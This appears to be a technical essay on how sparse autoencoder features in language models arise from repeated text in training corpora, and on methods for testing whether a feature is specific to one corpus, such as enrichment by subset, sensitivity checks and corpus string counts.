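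A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, so the best activation is $c$ itself, and the feature reduces the expected loss by $pc^2$. This holds only if the feature's activation is among the $k$ largest on those tokens and doesn't displace a useful feature.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real directions are not at right angles, so existing features may already rebuild part of a pattern. A new feature can then save only on what is left. In the example above, if features for web addresses and page layout already rebuilt two-thirds of the boilerplate's strength, the remaining strength would be 1, and the saving on each occurrence would fall from 6.25 to 0.25. A common quirk that resembles other text may therefore never get its own feature.

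Overlap can also help a quirk gain its own feature, through feature absorption. A feature for one journal's citations could include the direction for citations in general as well as its own. The SAE would then leave its general citation feature off on that journal's citations to reduce total activation, and the quirk's feature would be worth more than the formula predicts.

The formula also assumes that each pattern needs only one direction. Some patterns may be manifolds, continuous shapes such as a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering a manifold with more and more narrow features. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, one very common manifold took up so much of a dictionary of 100 million features that the dictionary covered only 3 million distinct patterns. They did not establish whether this happens in real SAEs. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds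 whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving early, which would make the problem much milder. If real dictionaries behave like the simulation, the lack of a feature for a rare pattern is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

Strength also varies from token to token, so $(c-\lambda/2)^2$ should be averaged over the tokens where $c > \lambda/2$. The formula describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find, especially where patterns are rare. However, Bricken and colleagues periodically took features that had stopped activating and reset them to match activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. This makes a rare but strong pattern more likely to get a feature than its average saving would suggest.

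For these reasons, the formula is better at explaining why frequency matters than at predicting which features a particular dictionary contains.

### Larger dictionaries split common contexts

A bigger dictionary has room for rarer patterns and also divides common ones more finely. Bricken and colleagues called this second effect feature splitting. The single base64 feature in their dictionary of 512 features became three at 4,096 and many more at 16,384. Together, the three seem to cover the same tokens as the original. Features in a larger dictionary can also merge parts of several features from a smaller one, so splitting does not always produce a tree.

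The saving formula shows why an SAE might split a common pattern before it learns a new one. Suppose that the boilerplate comes in two variants. Both have strength 3 along a shared direction, and each also has strength 1 along a second direction, positive for one variant and negative for the other. One feature for the shared direction leaves an error of 1 on every occurrence. Two features, one per variant, can each point straight at their own variant, which has a total strength of $\sqrt{3^2+1^2} \approx 3.16$. With $\lambda = 1$, the extra saving on each occurrence is

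$$(3.16 - 0.5)^2 - (3 - 0.5)^2 \approx 0.84$$

At 0.02% of tokens, this saving averages about 0.00017 per token of text, nearly three times the saving from the rival concept in the table. A second feature for the boilerplate would therefore save more than a first feature for the concept. Several features for one quirk suggest that the quirk is common and varied in the text used to train the dictionary, but they don't show that it is especially important to the language model.

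Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for the word "the" in their larger dictionaries, such as "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. Combining one feature for "the" with another for physics would be more economical, but they suspected that their method's sparsity penalty might favour the separate features. It does in the example above. Splitting the shared feature into two saves 0.84 on each occurrence, whereas keeping it and adding two more for the differences between variants would save only 0.25 and take three features in total.

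However, they thought the model itself probably has separate representations of "the" in different contexts, to some extent. If it represented "the" and physics independently, it could only add the predictions from each. A dedicated direction for "the" in physics allows sharper predictions. A narrow feature can therefore come from the model, the sparsity penalty or both.

Dictionary size also affects which quirks are visible. The licence phrase, for example, has its series of features only in the larger dictionaries. Very small dictionaries contained features that respond to every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word, and in larger dictionaries these split into features for "P" in different contexts. If a quirk has a feature in one model's dictionary of 32,768 features but none in another model's dictionary of 4,096, the difference in size could explain this even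 if the corpora don't differ.

### Duplication in the Pile and OpenWebText

The Pile contains many exact duplicates, many of them deliberate. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared whole documents and found that 139 million of the Pile's 210.6 million, or 66%, had at least one exact copy. These documents contained 64.6 million distinct texts, so keeping one copy of each would remove about 35% of the corpus's documents. They attributed the duplication to oversampling. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced the corpus, explains that its creators included some sources up to three times and increased the weight of academic text the most. That choice raises $p$ for anything common in scientific papers, including the PLOS abbreviations.

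The Pile's creators removed near-duplicates from two subsets, OpenWebText2 and the general web pages, where they found duplicate rates of 28% and 26%. They did not have enough memory to deduplicate the whole dataset.

In a newer count, *Zyda* (2024) combined several public datasets and identified roughly 90 million Pile documents with duplicates in the Pile or in the other datasets. It traced 35% of the duplicates to the Pile, 24% to StarCoder, a collection of source code, and 17% to SlimPajama. Duplicates within the Pile would number about 32 million documents, far below the count by Elazar and colleagues. Differences in filtering and matching probably account for much of the gap. The overlap with other datasets matters more here because StarCoder and SlimPajama contain many of the documents Pythia was trained on. A feature shared by Pythia and a model trained on either dataset could therefore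 still depend on that common text.

Elazar and colleagues found no exact duplicates among OpenWebText's 8 million documents. Yet the "Advertisement" feature in GPT-2 small is active on 0.043% of tokens, which would be more than three million tokens over the whole corpus. Comparing whole documents misses repeated page templates, just as it misses repeated licence headers. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, suggests that common templates may occur millions of times in text collected from the web.

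Counting repeated passages finds more of this kind of text. Shilov and colleagues sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens that each occur between 32 and about 1,000 times in a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. Almost 30% also had at least one variant with no more than 4 tokens changed. For 10%, the variants outnumbered the exact copies, so an exact search would find less than half of the repetitions of those passages. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only variants that were themselves repeated.

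Some templates in the Pile make up entire documents. Elazar and colleagues found them by looking for unusually common document lengths. One group consists of documents of 9, 18 or 36 tokens, each corresponding to a different publication in a medical journal. Another consists of 20-token metadata files that the Unity game engine generates automatically. The documents in such a group can all differ slightly, so a count of exact duplicates can miss them all, even though a model is trained on nearly the same text each time.

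## What would count as a feature of any capable language model

Repetition explains how a string such as "Advertisement" can get a feature in one model. Whether another model would have the same feature depends on how the two models differ and how closely two features must match to count as the same.

### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim they called universality. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, came from image-recognition networks. A couple of simple features, such as curve detectors, had appeared in several architectures and after training on either of two photo collections.

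They also warned that two different features can be highly correlated. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies respond to many of the same pictures. Similarly, a feature for the word "Advertisement" and a feature for any short line between paragraphs would activate in the same places on most news pages, though only the first is about advertising.

Anyone claiming that a feature is universal also has to specify what differed between the models they compared. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) list possible differences in the model (its random seed, size or architecture), the data (its amount, order or content) and the training method. They compared GPT-2 models that differed only in seed, which they took to be the smallest possible difference, so their result gives a rough upper bound on how similar models with larger differences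 would be.

Comparing models trained on the same corpus with different seeds cannot show whether a feature depends on that corpus. This limitation applies to the five copies of GPT-2 small trained on OpenWebText, and also to the PLOS feature, which represents the abbreviations of three journals. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model on the Pile with a different seed, and it has a feature whose activations have a correlation of 0.98 with those of the PLOS feature in the first model. The PLOS feature would therefore count as almost perfectly universal by this test.

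Gurnee and colleagues also separate four levels at which models can agree. The last column of the table applies each level to licence text.

| Level | What the models share | Example from Gurnee and colleagues | Licence text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Outputs for the same inputs | The same next-token predictions | Both models complete the warranty disclaimer |
| Algorithmic | The steps of the computation | The same method for sorting strings | Both complete it through a chain of memorised steps |
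| Representational | The information in their activations | The position of a token in the text | Both sets of activations reveal that the passage is a licence |
| Implementation | Individual parts with the same job | A neuron for French | Both have a neuron for licences |

SAE features fall between the last two levels, because two models can hold the same information about licences while only one model's dictionary has a licence feature.

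### Models of the same world

The most ambitious argument for universality is that capable models resemble each other because they model the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency strengthens as they grow. These reasons apply best to features that help with many tasks, and less well to a feature for one web template, which helps only with that template.

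They also derived convergence mathematically for an idealised world. In it, a learner has to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. If $f(x)$ is its representation of observation $x$, the best solution satisfies

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information, which is high if they occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, these probabilities are the same for photographs as for captions. A vision model and a language model would therefore arrive at the same geometry.

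The derivation assumes that both learners observe the same events, but learners trained on different text corpora don't. "Advertisement" and "Continue" often occur together in a corpus of news pages and hardly ever in a corpus of novels. Huh and colleagues accept that models cannot converge if they have access to fundamentally different information. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that claiming models converge on the statistics of their observations is weaker than claiming they recover the structure of reality. Those statistics include any template that fills millions of pages.

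The natural abstraction argument is similar: many different minds in one environment should arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this is guaranteed for two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with hidden variables of its own. A hidden variable $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

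$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda=g_1(X_1)=g_2(X_2)$$

The first condition is that $\Lambda$ accounts for everything that connects the two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the second is that $\Lambda$ can be worked out from either observation alone. In the standard example, $\Lambda$ is the temperature of a gas, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of two distant parts of it. The parts are independent given the temperature, and the temperature can be worked out from either part.

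They proved that if one agent's variable is natural, it can be computed from the other agent's variables, because whatever the other agent uses to explain the connection between the two observations must include any information that both reveal. No other kind of variable has this guarantee, since the other agent could use $X_1$ as its explanation. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result.

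Licence text comes close to meeting both conditions. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two halves of a licence header. Either half identifies the licence, and once the licence is known, one half adds almost nothing about the other. The identity of the licence is nearly as natural as temperature, even though the halves are related only because the text is copied. The theorem covers only agents that already agree about such text, so it doesn't apply to a model that has never seen a licence. Where it does apply, it guarantees only that the other model's variables determine the licence, perhaps in combination, so the licence may not have a feature of its own.

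### Evidence for and against convergence

Huh and colleagues tested their hypothesis with 1,024 pairs of images and captions. For each pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours of the image in a vision model and of the caption in a language model, then measured what fraction of neighbours the two sets shared. Better language models scored higher, but the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

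Koepke, Zverev and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the score depends heavily on the number of candidates. For one pair of models, it fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small sample, two models may share a nearest neighbour only because the sample contains nothing closer. Better language models also tended to score higher, but this trend levelled off for recent models. However, agreement between models that take the same kind of input stayed stable as the sample grew, so this objection is weaker when both models are language models.

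Direct comparisons of language models also find more agreement on broad structure than on fine structure. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) tested 16 models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They ranked pairs of sentences by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. On web text, the correlation was about 0.53 across all pairs but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours.

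Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Wider and deeper models can score higher by chance, so they corrected for this by shuffling which caption went with which image. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. But they measured how agreement grows with ability, whereas Wu and Khosla measured the amount of agreement. Gröger and colleagues also found that models don't converge on the distances between neighbours, which Wu and Khosla compared.

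Some of the measured similarity does not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports higher CKA scores for untrained models than for trained ones, which points to architecture as a cause. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that architecture predicted CKA better than the data source or the organisation that trained the model. It describes the convergence of most tested models as closer to shared training-data statistics than to a "platonic" abstraction, but leaves the question open.

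The results support broad agreement between models that weakens for fine distinctions. All these scores are averages over whole representations. A feature for one journal's citations marks a very fine distinction and is active on a tiny share of tokens, so even a high score would be little evidence that another model has it.

### Dictionaries without a single true list

A second position is that a model has no single correct list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the SAE's random seed and found that most features in some dictionaries had no close match in a dictionary trained from another seed. They concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. The SAE's loss has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), and different starting points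 lead to different ones.

One unmatched feature, from a dictionary for Pythia-160M, responds to "the" and other common words in legal language such as disclaimers and licensing terms. Its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1 for picking out the passages where the feature is active. The explanation for its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, which was about punctuation and short connecting words, scored 0.46. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so the feature's absence from one of them can't reflect a difference in what the model learned.

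In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) propose that the features in a true list would have to be unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts. They tested completeness by moving features between GPT-2 small dictionaries of different sizes. A dictionary of 1,536 features had a "make sure" feature with no counterpart in a dictionary of 768, and adding such features to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions.

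One way to test whether features have smaller parts is to train a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary. In a dictionary of 49,152 features, the second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, fame, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These breakdowns are incomplete, since the second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, a journal feature might split in the same way, into general features for citations, biology and abbreviations. The combination would then be specific to the corpus even if none of its parts were.

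The sparsity penalty can favour such combinations, as with "the" in physics. For three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features and activate two for a blue square, while a larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only one. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a true list of features exists, and recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. On this view, asking whether any capable model would have a certain feature makes sense only for a stated dictionary size and training method. The information behind the feature can still be general, and researchers can look for it without a dictionary.

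### Generality with a condition

A third position is that features are general if the model has seen enough of the right text. Base64 is the best example. Bricken and colleagues had already found a base64 neuron in one-layer models with a different activation function. A base64 feature appeared so reliably in their dictionaries that they checked for it to see whether a training run had worked. They reasoned that a feature that helps one model represent a dataset will probably help other models do so too.

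Evidence from factual knowledge supports this view. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, and counted how often the two related items occurred together in the training text of earlier OLMo models and of GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile. Once the average count for a relation passed a threshold, the model was very likely to represent that relation linearly, even early in training.

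The formula from Huh and colleagues suggests why the exact amount of text may matter little beyond some point. Suppose two words occur only in one source, which makes up a share $s$ of the corpus. Let $q_a$, $q_b$ and $q_{ab}$ be the probabilities of each word and of the pair within that source. Their pointwise mutual information in the whole corpus is

$$\log\frac{s\,q_{ab}}{(s\,q_a)(s\,q_b)} = \log\frac{q_{ab}}{q_a q_b} - \log s$$

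Changing the share therefore shifts every such pair by the same amount and leaves the relations between them unchanged. Only removing the source altogether destroys the pattern. This is true of an ideal learner, but a real model with limited capacity may ignore a rare source. Larger models need fewer repeats to learn a sequence, so more capable models may represent more of the oddities in their corpora.

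The conditional view is weak because it can make any feature count as general. Any model that sees "Advertisement" often enough between paragraphs will probably represent it, just as it would base64. The claim that a feature is general is informative only if it specifies what text the feature needs and how likely another developer's corpus is to contain that text.

### Capable models trained on what?

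The Pile, StarCoder and SlimPajama overlap, which is one sign that language models are not trained on independent corpora. Licence text is especially widespread because licences such as the MIT licence require their notice to be included in all copies of the software. A licence feature could therefore appear in every capable model trained on public code, and so meet the definition of a general feature, even though it exists because the same text was copied many times.

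It helps to grade features by how large a change of text they survive. The examples below are only plausible candidates.

| Grade | What the feature survives | What removes it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to one corpus | A new seed | Another developer's choice or cleaning of documents | Journal names in a particular citation format |
| Tied to shared sources | A change to another corpus with the same sources | Removing those sources from every corpus | Standard licence wording |
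| Survives a change of sources | Training on corpora with no documents or copied passages in common | Removing the underlying pattern from the language or subject | Working out who received something in a sentence |

Whether a feature tied to shared sources counts as a feature of any capable language model depends on the purpose of the question. Someone predicting what the next large model will contain should expect a licence feature. That doesn't mean a model needs one to write software, because a developer could probably strip the licence headers from the training code with little effect on programming ability.

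Evidence for the highest grade requires models whose training text has almost nothing in common. *The Same But Different* (2024) comes close by comparing GPT-2 small with a model of the same architecture trained only on Chinese. Both models used largely similar circuits to finish sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. However, one type of attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, appeared only in the English circuit, and another type appeared only in the Chinese one. The models therefore used the same algorithm but implemented it partly differently. The shared architecture may explain some of the similarity, and the study compared circuits, so it does not show that SAE features would match equally well.

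### Corpus-specific features can be real

A feature that depends on one corpus can still be a real part of the model's computation, because representing that corpus's oddities lowers training loss. Both PLOS features that Bricken and colleagues matched strongly promote the full stop, so they serve the same useful function in two separately trained models.

Bricken and colleagues treated recurrence across models as evidence that features are more than artefacts of training an SAE. But they added that SAE training might produce the same artefacts consistently. For example, the sparsity penalty could produce a "blue square" feature in every large dictionary, even if every model represented colour and shape separately. A feature can therefore recur widely without being a unit of any model's computation.

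Intervening on a feature is a more direct test of whether a model uses it. For example, switching off the DNA feature made the model's predictions worse, and that experiment needed no second model. If turning down GPT-2's "Advertisement" feature stopped GPT-2 from inserting the word into news stories it writes, that would show that GPT-2 uses the feature, even if no other model had a similar one.

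## Testing a feature on other text and counting its triggers

Without any further training, a researcher can run the same model and SAE on different text to see where else a feature is active, and can search the pretraining corpus for the string that seems to trigger it. These tests of whether a feature is corpus-specific take the least compute. Both start from a guess about what the feature responds to, and that guess can depend on which text the researcher happened to read.

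### One neuron with three apparent meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. They used four datasets: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other Wikipedia sentences and 198,085 sentences from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the values of the 768 neurons in BERT's final layer at the marker that opens the sentence, then listed the ten sentences in each dataset with the highest values for a given neuron.

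On the Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active for questions about what a song means. On the question-answering passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described events such as an air battle in 1940. On the novels, those sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have found a clear pattern and wrongly concluded that it explained the neuron.

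Neuron 221 was not unusual, as neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Pairs of annotators looked for these patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. They also both found one in 82% of the top-ten sets for random directions in activation space, so a clear pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a direction has any special role in the model.

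Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so their top sentences come from different regions too. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the top sentences in each dataset tend to resemble each other. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6.

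Some directions kept part of their meaning across datasets. Within any one dataset, 23 to 30% of pairs of a neuron and a common token showed a steady trend, in which the token became more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept global if its direction represents it everywhere, and dataset-level if the direction represents it only in the region that one dataset occupies. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

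Image models have the same problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier with each of two photo collections, and 60 neurons got very different labels from the two. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. They advised using images similar to the model's training data. For language models, this advice is compatible with using several datasets, because text like the pretraining corpus shows what a feature usually does and other text shows whether that description holds elsewhere.

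### SAE features on other text

A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so every dataset has ten sentences with the highest values, even if it doesn't contain the neuron's real trigger. An SAE feature is off on most tokens, so it should stay off throughout a text that lacks its trigger.

The main evidence comes from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public web corpus, and recorded how often each feature in a dictionary of about 131,000 was active. On average per layer, 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times and 15% were never active. On the Pile without its copyrighted parts, which they considered closer to the SAE's training text, 15% were active no more than 200 times and 1% were never active. Most of the features that were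 never active on RedPajama must therefore have been active on the Pile. In a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 features, around 10% were active fewer than 200 times on RedPajama, which suggested to them that the larger dictionary had learned more dataset-specific features.

The active features were about equally interpretable on either text. In a test where a model uses a feature's label to decide which passages activate it, the median accuracy was 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile, compared with 0.51 for random labels. However, this doesn't rule out the BERT illusion, because neuron 221 also had an easily described pattern on each dataset, but the descriptions differed. A better check would be to write a label from one corpus and score it on the other.

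Weak activations can also bring the illusion back. If the new text lacks a feature's trigger, the top examples on the dashboard may be ones that would rank near the bottom on text that contains it, and these are often unrelated to each other. Comparing the feature's highest activation on the new text with its highest on the old text can reveal this. If the new maximum is a tenth of the old one, a pattern among the new top examples is weak evidence of what the feature normally does.

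An SAE feature can fail to activate on text similar to the text that usually activates it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 examples of text that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones, without showing it the feature's label. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had a label scoring at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

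Poor generated texts do not seem to explain why some features failed to activate. Human judges rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of additional real examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. But Tian and colleagues had to exclude any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, so their results do not cover the rarest features, which may include many of the corpus-specific ones.

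### Collecting examples and merging copies

The procedure starts with text as close as possible to the pretraining corpus. The activation strength, surrounding text, document and part of the corpus are worth saving for every token where the feature is active. The prompts should be as long as those used to train the SAE. In the test on RedPajama, 15% of features were silent with 256-token prompts, compared with 5% with 1,024-token prompts, the length used in training.

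The examples should cover the whole range of activation strengths. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that was labeled from its top examples alone as being about buffers that separate or protect things. A label written from the whole range also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and raised accuracy on unseen passages from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the explaining model wrote a good label about food and leftovers when it saw only top examples, with an accuracy of 0.89, but a vague one about prepositions and articles when it saw examples from the whole range, with an accuracy of 0.54. The safest approach is to write one description from each sample and test both on new passages.

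The next step is to merge near-copies, for example by cutting out a window of text around each active token, grouping the windows that share nearly all their tokens, and counting the groups. Tian and colleagues found that only 3.7% of pairs of activating examples for the same feature shared a run of five or more tokens. If most of a feature's pairs share a long run, the feature probably responds to copied text.

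Using both a wide and a narrow window helps to distinguish a copied passage from a short template in changing surroundings. With 50 tokens on either side, copies of a licence header would merge into a few groups, but cases of "Advertisement" would not, because the news paragraphs around the word differ every time. With two or three tokens on either side, most cases of "Advertisement" would merge because they share the line breaks around the word.

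Merging repeated triggers into groups removes the repetition that may have produced the feature, so both the raw count and the number of groups are needed. The raw count shows how often the feature is active, and the number of groups shows how varied its triggers are. The number of distinct documents is also useful, because a thousand activations from one long file are little better than one example.

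### Density and enrichment by subset

Density and enrichment show where in a corpus a feature is active. If the feature is active on $a_S$ of the $n_S$ tokens in subset $S$, and on $a$ of the $n$ tokens in the whole sample, then

$$\text{density in } S = \frac{a_S}{n_S}, \qquad \text{enrichment in } S = \frac{a_S/n_S}{a/n}$$

An enrichment of 1 means the feature is as common in the subset as in the whole sample. The table below uses invented numbers for a possible licence feature in a sample of 10 million tokens from the Pile.

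| Subset | Tokens | Active tokens | Density | Enrichment | Distinct passages | Enrichment after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,000,000 | 1,600 | 0.16% | 8.0 | 200 | 4.0 |
| General web pages | 2,500,000 | 250 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 150 | 1.2 |
| PubMed Central | 1,500,000 | 30 | 0.002% | 0.1 | 30 | 0.4 |
| FreeLaw | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.002% | 0.1 | 20 | 0.4 |
| All others | 4,000,000 | 100 | 0.0025% | 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 |
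| Whole sample | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.02% | 1.0 | 500 | 1.0 |

The last column counts distinct passages instead of active tokens and keeps the same token totals. Merging copies reduces source code's share of the activity from 80% to 40% and makes web pages slightly enriched. Source code is still enriched, but half of its apparent enrichment came from copies. The 150 distinct passages from web pages are also worth checking, because they may be unrelated to licences.

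Enrichment has an upper limit of $n/n_S$, which it reaches when all the activity is in subset $S$. The limit is 10 for GitHub in this table, but it would be 1,000 for a subset with 0.1% of the tokens. A small subset can have a very high enrichment from only a few activations, so the raw count should always appear next to the ratio.

A feature can be highly enriched in one source without being corpus-specific. For example, a Python syntax feature would be enriched in GitHub, but it should recur in any model trained on enough Python. Enrichment narrows down which source a feature depends on, which helps in choosing the next text to test. High enrichment is better evidence that a feature is corpus-specific when only a few distinct passages trigger it.

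The calculation is easy for the Pile, where each document is labeled with its subset. OpenWebText has no subsets, so a researcher studying GPT-2 has to define groups, for example by publisher. Grouping by publisher would show whether the "Advertisement" feature's activity comes from many news sites or a few.

### How much text is enough

The Neuronpedia dashboard for the "Advertisement" feature draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens in total. A feature with density $p$ is expected to be active on $np$ of $n$ tokens.

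| Density | Expected active tokens on this dashboard | Text needed for 100 active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.043% ("Advertisement") | about 1,350 | 230,000 tokens |
| 0.005% | about 160 | 2 million tokens |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 | 100 million tokens |

A sample of this size is ample for the "Advertisement" feature, even after dividing it among publishers, but far too small for a one-in-a-million feature. With three activations, the 95% confidence interval for the density runs from about 0.2 to 2.8 in a million, and three passages are too few to show what the feature responds to.

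If a feature is never active in the sample, its density is probably low, and the sample size determines how low. If tokens are independent, the probability of no activation in $n$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest density that is still compatible with silence at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,145,728 tokens, the bound is about 0.95 in a million, so a feature that never activates on the dashboard's text probably activates on fewer than one in a million tokens of similar text.

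Tokens are not independent, though, which weakens the bound. Suppose a feature for DNA is active on 50 tokens whenever a sequence appears. Its activations then come in clusters of 50, so detecting the feature depends on the chance of hitting a cluster, and the bound rises by a factor of 50, to about 48 in a million. Repeated documents have a similar effect, because a hundred copies of one page test the feature on only one page. The simple bound is more accurate for isolated triggers such as a journal abbreviation, but a single paper can contain dozens of citations in the same format. Counting documents instead of tokens gives a safer figure.

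### Silence on text from another source

After measuring how the feature behaves on familiar text, the researcher repeats the measurements on text from another source. For a Pythia feature, this could be a recent web crawl or a collection of code that postdates the Pile. The new text should contain the suspected trigger, ideally in different contexts.

A feature can be in the dictionary, and not be tied to the old corpus, even if it never activates on text that lacks its trigger, so it is a common mistake to treat such a result as evidence otherwise. For example, GPT-2's "Advertisement" feature may well not activate on Wikipedia, where articles have no advertising markers between paragraphs. The feature is still in the dictionary, and GPT-2 still represents whatever the feature represents.

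To avoid this, the researcher should count the triggers in the new text before looking at the activations. If the text has $t$ triggers and the feature has sensitivity $s$, the probability that it misses all of them is $(1-s)^t$, assuming each trigger is an independent trial. For a feature with a sensitivity of 0.5, five triggers bring this probability down to 3%. With a sensitivity of 0.2, the feature would miss all five a third of the time, and it would take 14 triggers to bring the probability below 5%.

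If the new text contains many triggers but the feature does not activate on them, the description was too broad. For example, the feature may activate only when the word appears with the rest of a publisher's template. If the feature also activates in places without the trigger, the description was too narrow. If it activates on the trigger and little else, the description holds across sources.

The test measures the range of text that one model's feature responds to, not whether another model has the feature. A feature that GPT-2 learned from one site's template may also respond to the same word on a page written years later. The researcher needs to know this range before looking for a counterpart in another model.

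### Labels that name the wrong trigger

Searching a corpus requires a string, which can be taken from the feature's automatic label, but the label may be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as instructions for web development. Texts generated from that label did not activate the feature, which responds to the programming language Dart, including the names of particular code packages. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

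These are selected cases, but bad labels are common enough to distort research. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined the apparent mistakes of a model that was trained to describe features and scored against existing labels. It attributed 43.5% of the mistakes to poor labels and 27% to the model. For example, a feature for phrases such as "rather than" and "not" was labeled as a feature for technical terms in computing.

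Labels that are too narrow are more dangerous than labels that are too broad when looking for corpus-specific features. If a feature responds to any short line between paragraphs but its label names only the word "Advertisement", a search for that word will make a fairly general feature look like a quirk of news pages. A label that is too broad can make a corpus-specific feature look general. For example, a feature that responds to "Hates" in film titles would sound like something every language model needs if it were labeled "third-person singular verbs".

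Two fractions help catch both errors: the share of active tokens that the proposed trigger accounts for, and the share of the trigger's occurrences on which the feature is active. The "Advertisement" feature should be active about 1,350 times on its dashboard text. If the word occurs there only 400 times, the feature must also respond to something else. If it occurs 5,000 times, the word alone must not be enough to activate the feature. It is best to calculate the first fraction separately for strong and weak activations, since a good label often fails on the weak ones. Altering the trigger and ablating the feature (switching it off) are more direct checks but take more work.

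### Counting the trigger in the pretraining corpus

Search engines for pretraining corpora can now count how often a string occurs in hundreds of billions of tokens in a fraction of a second. One of them, infini-gram, uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a string are next to each other in this list, so the engine only has to find the first and last to count them all.

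infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page lists the corpora that anyone can search. They include the Pile's training set, at 383 billion tokens, as well as C4, RedPajama, Dolma and the training data of the OLMo 2 models. The engine returns counts and matching documents, and it can also find two strings that occur within 100 tokens of each other. A search for "Advertisement" near "Continue reading" would be a better test of a news template than a search for either alone.

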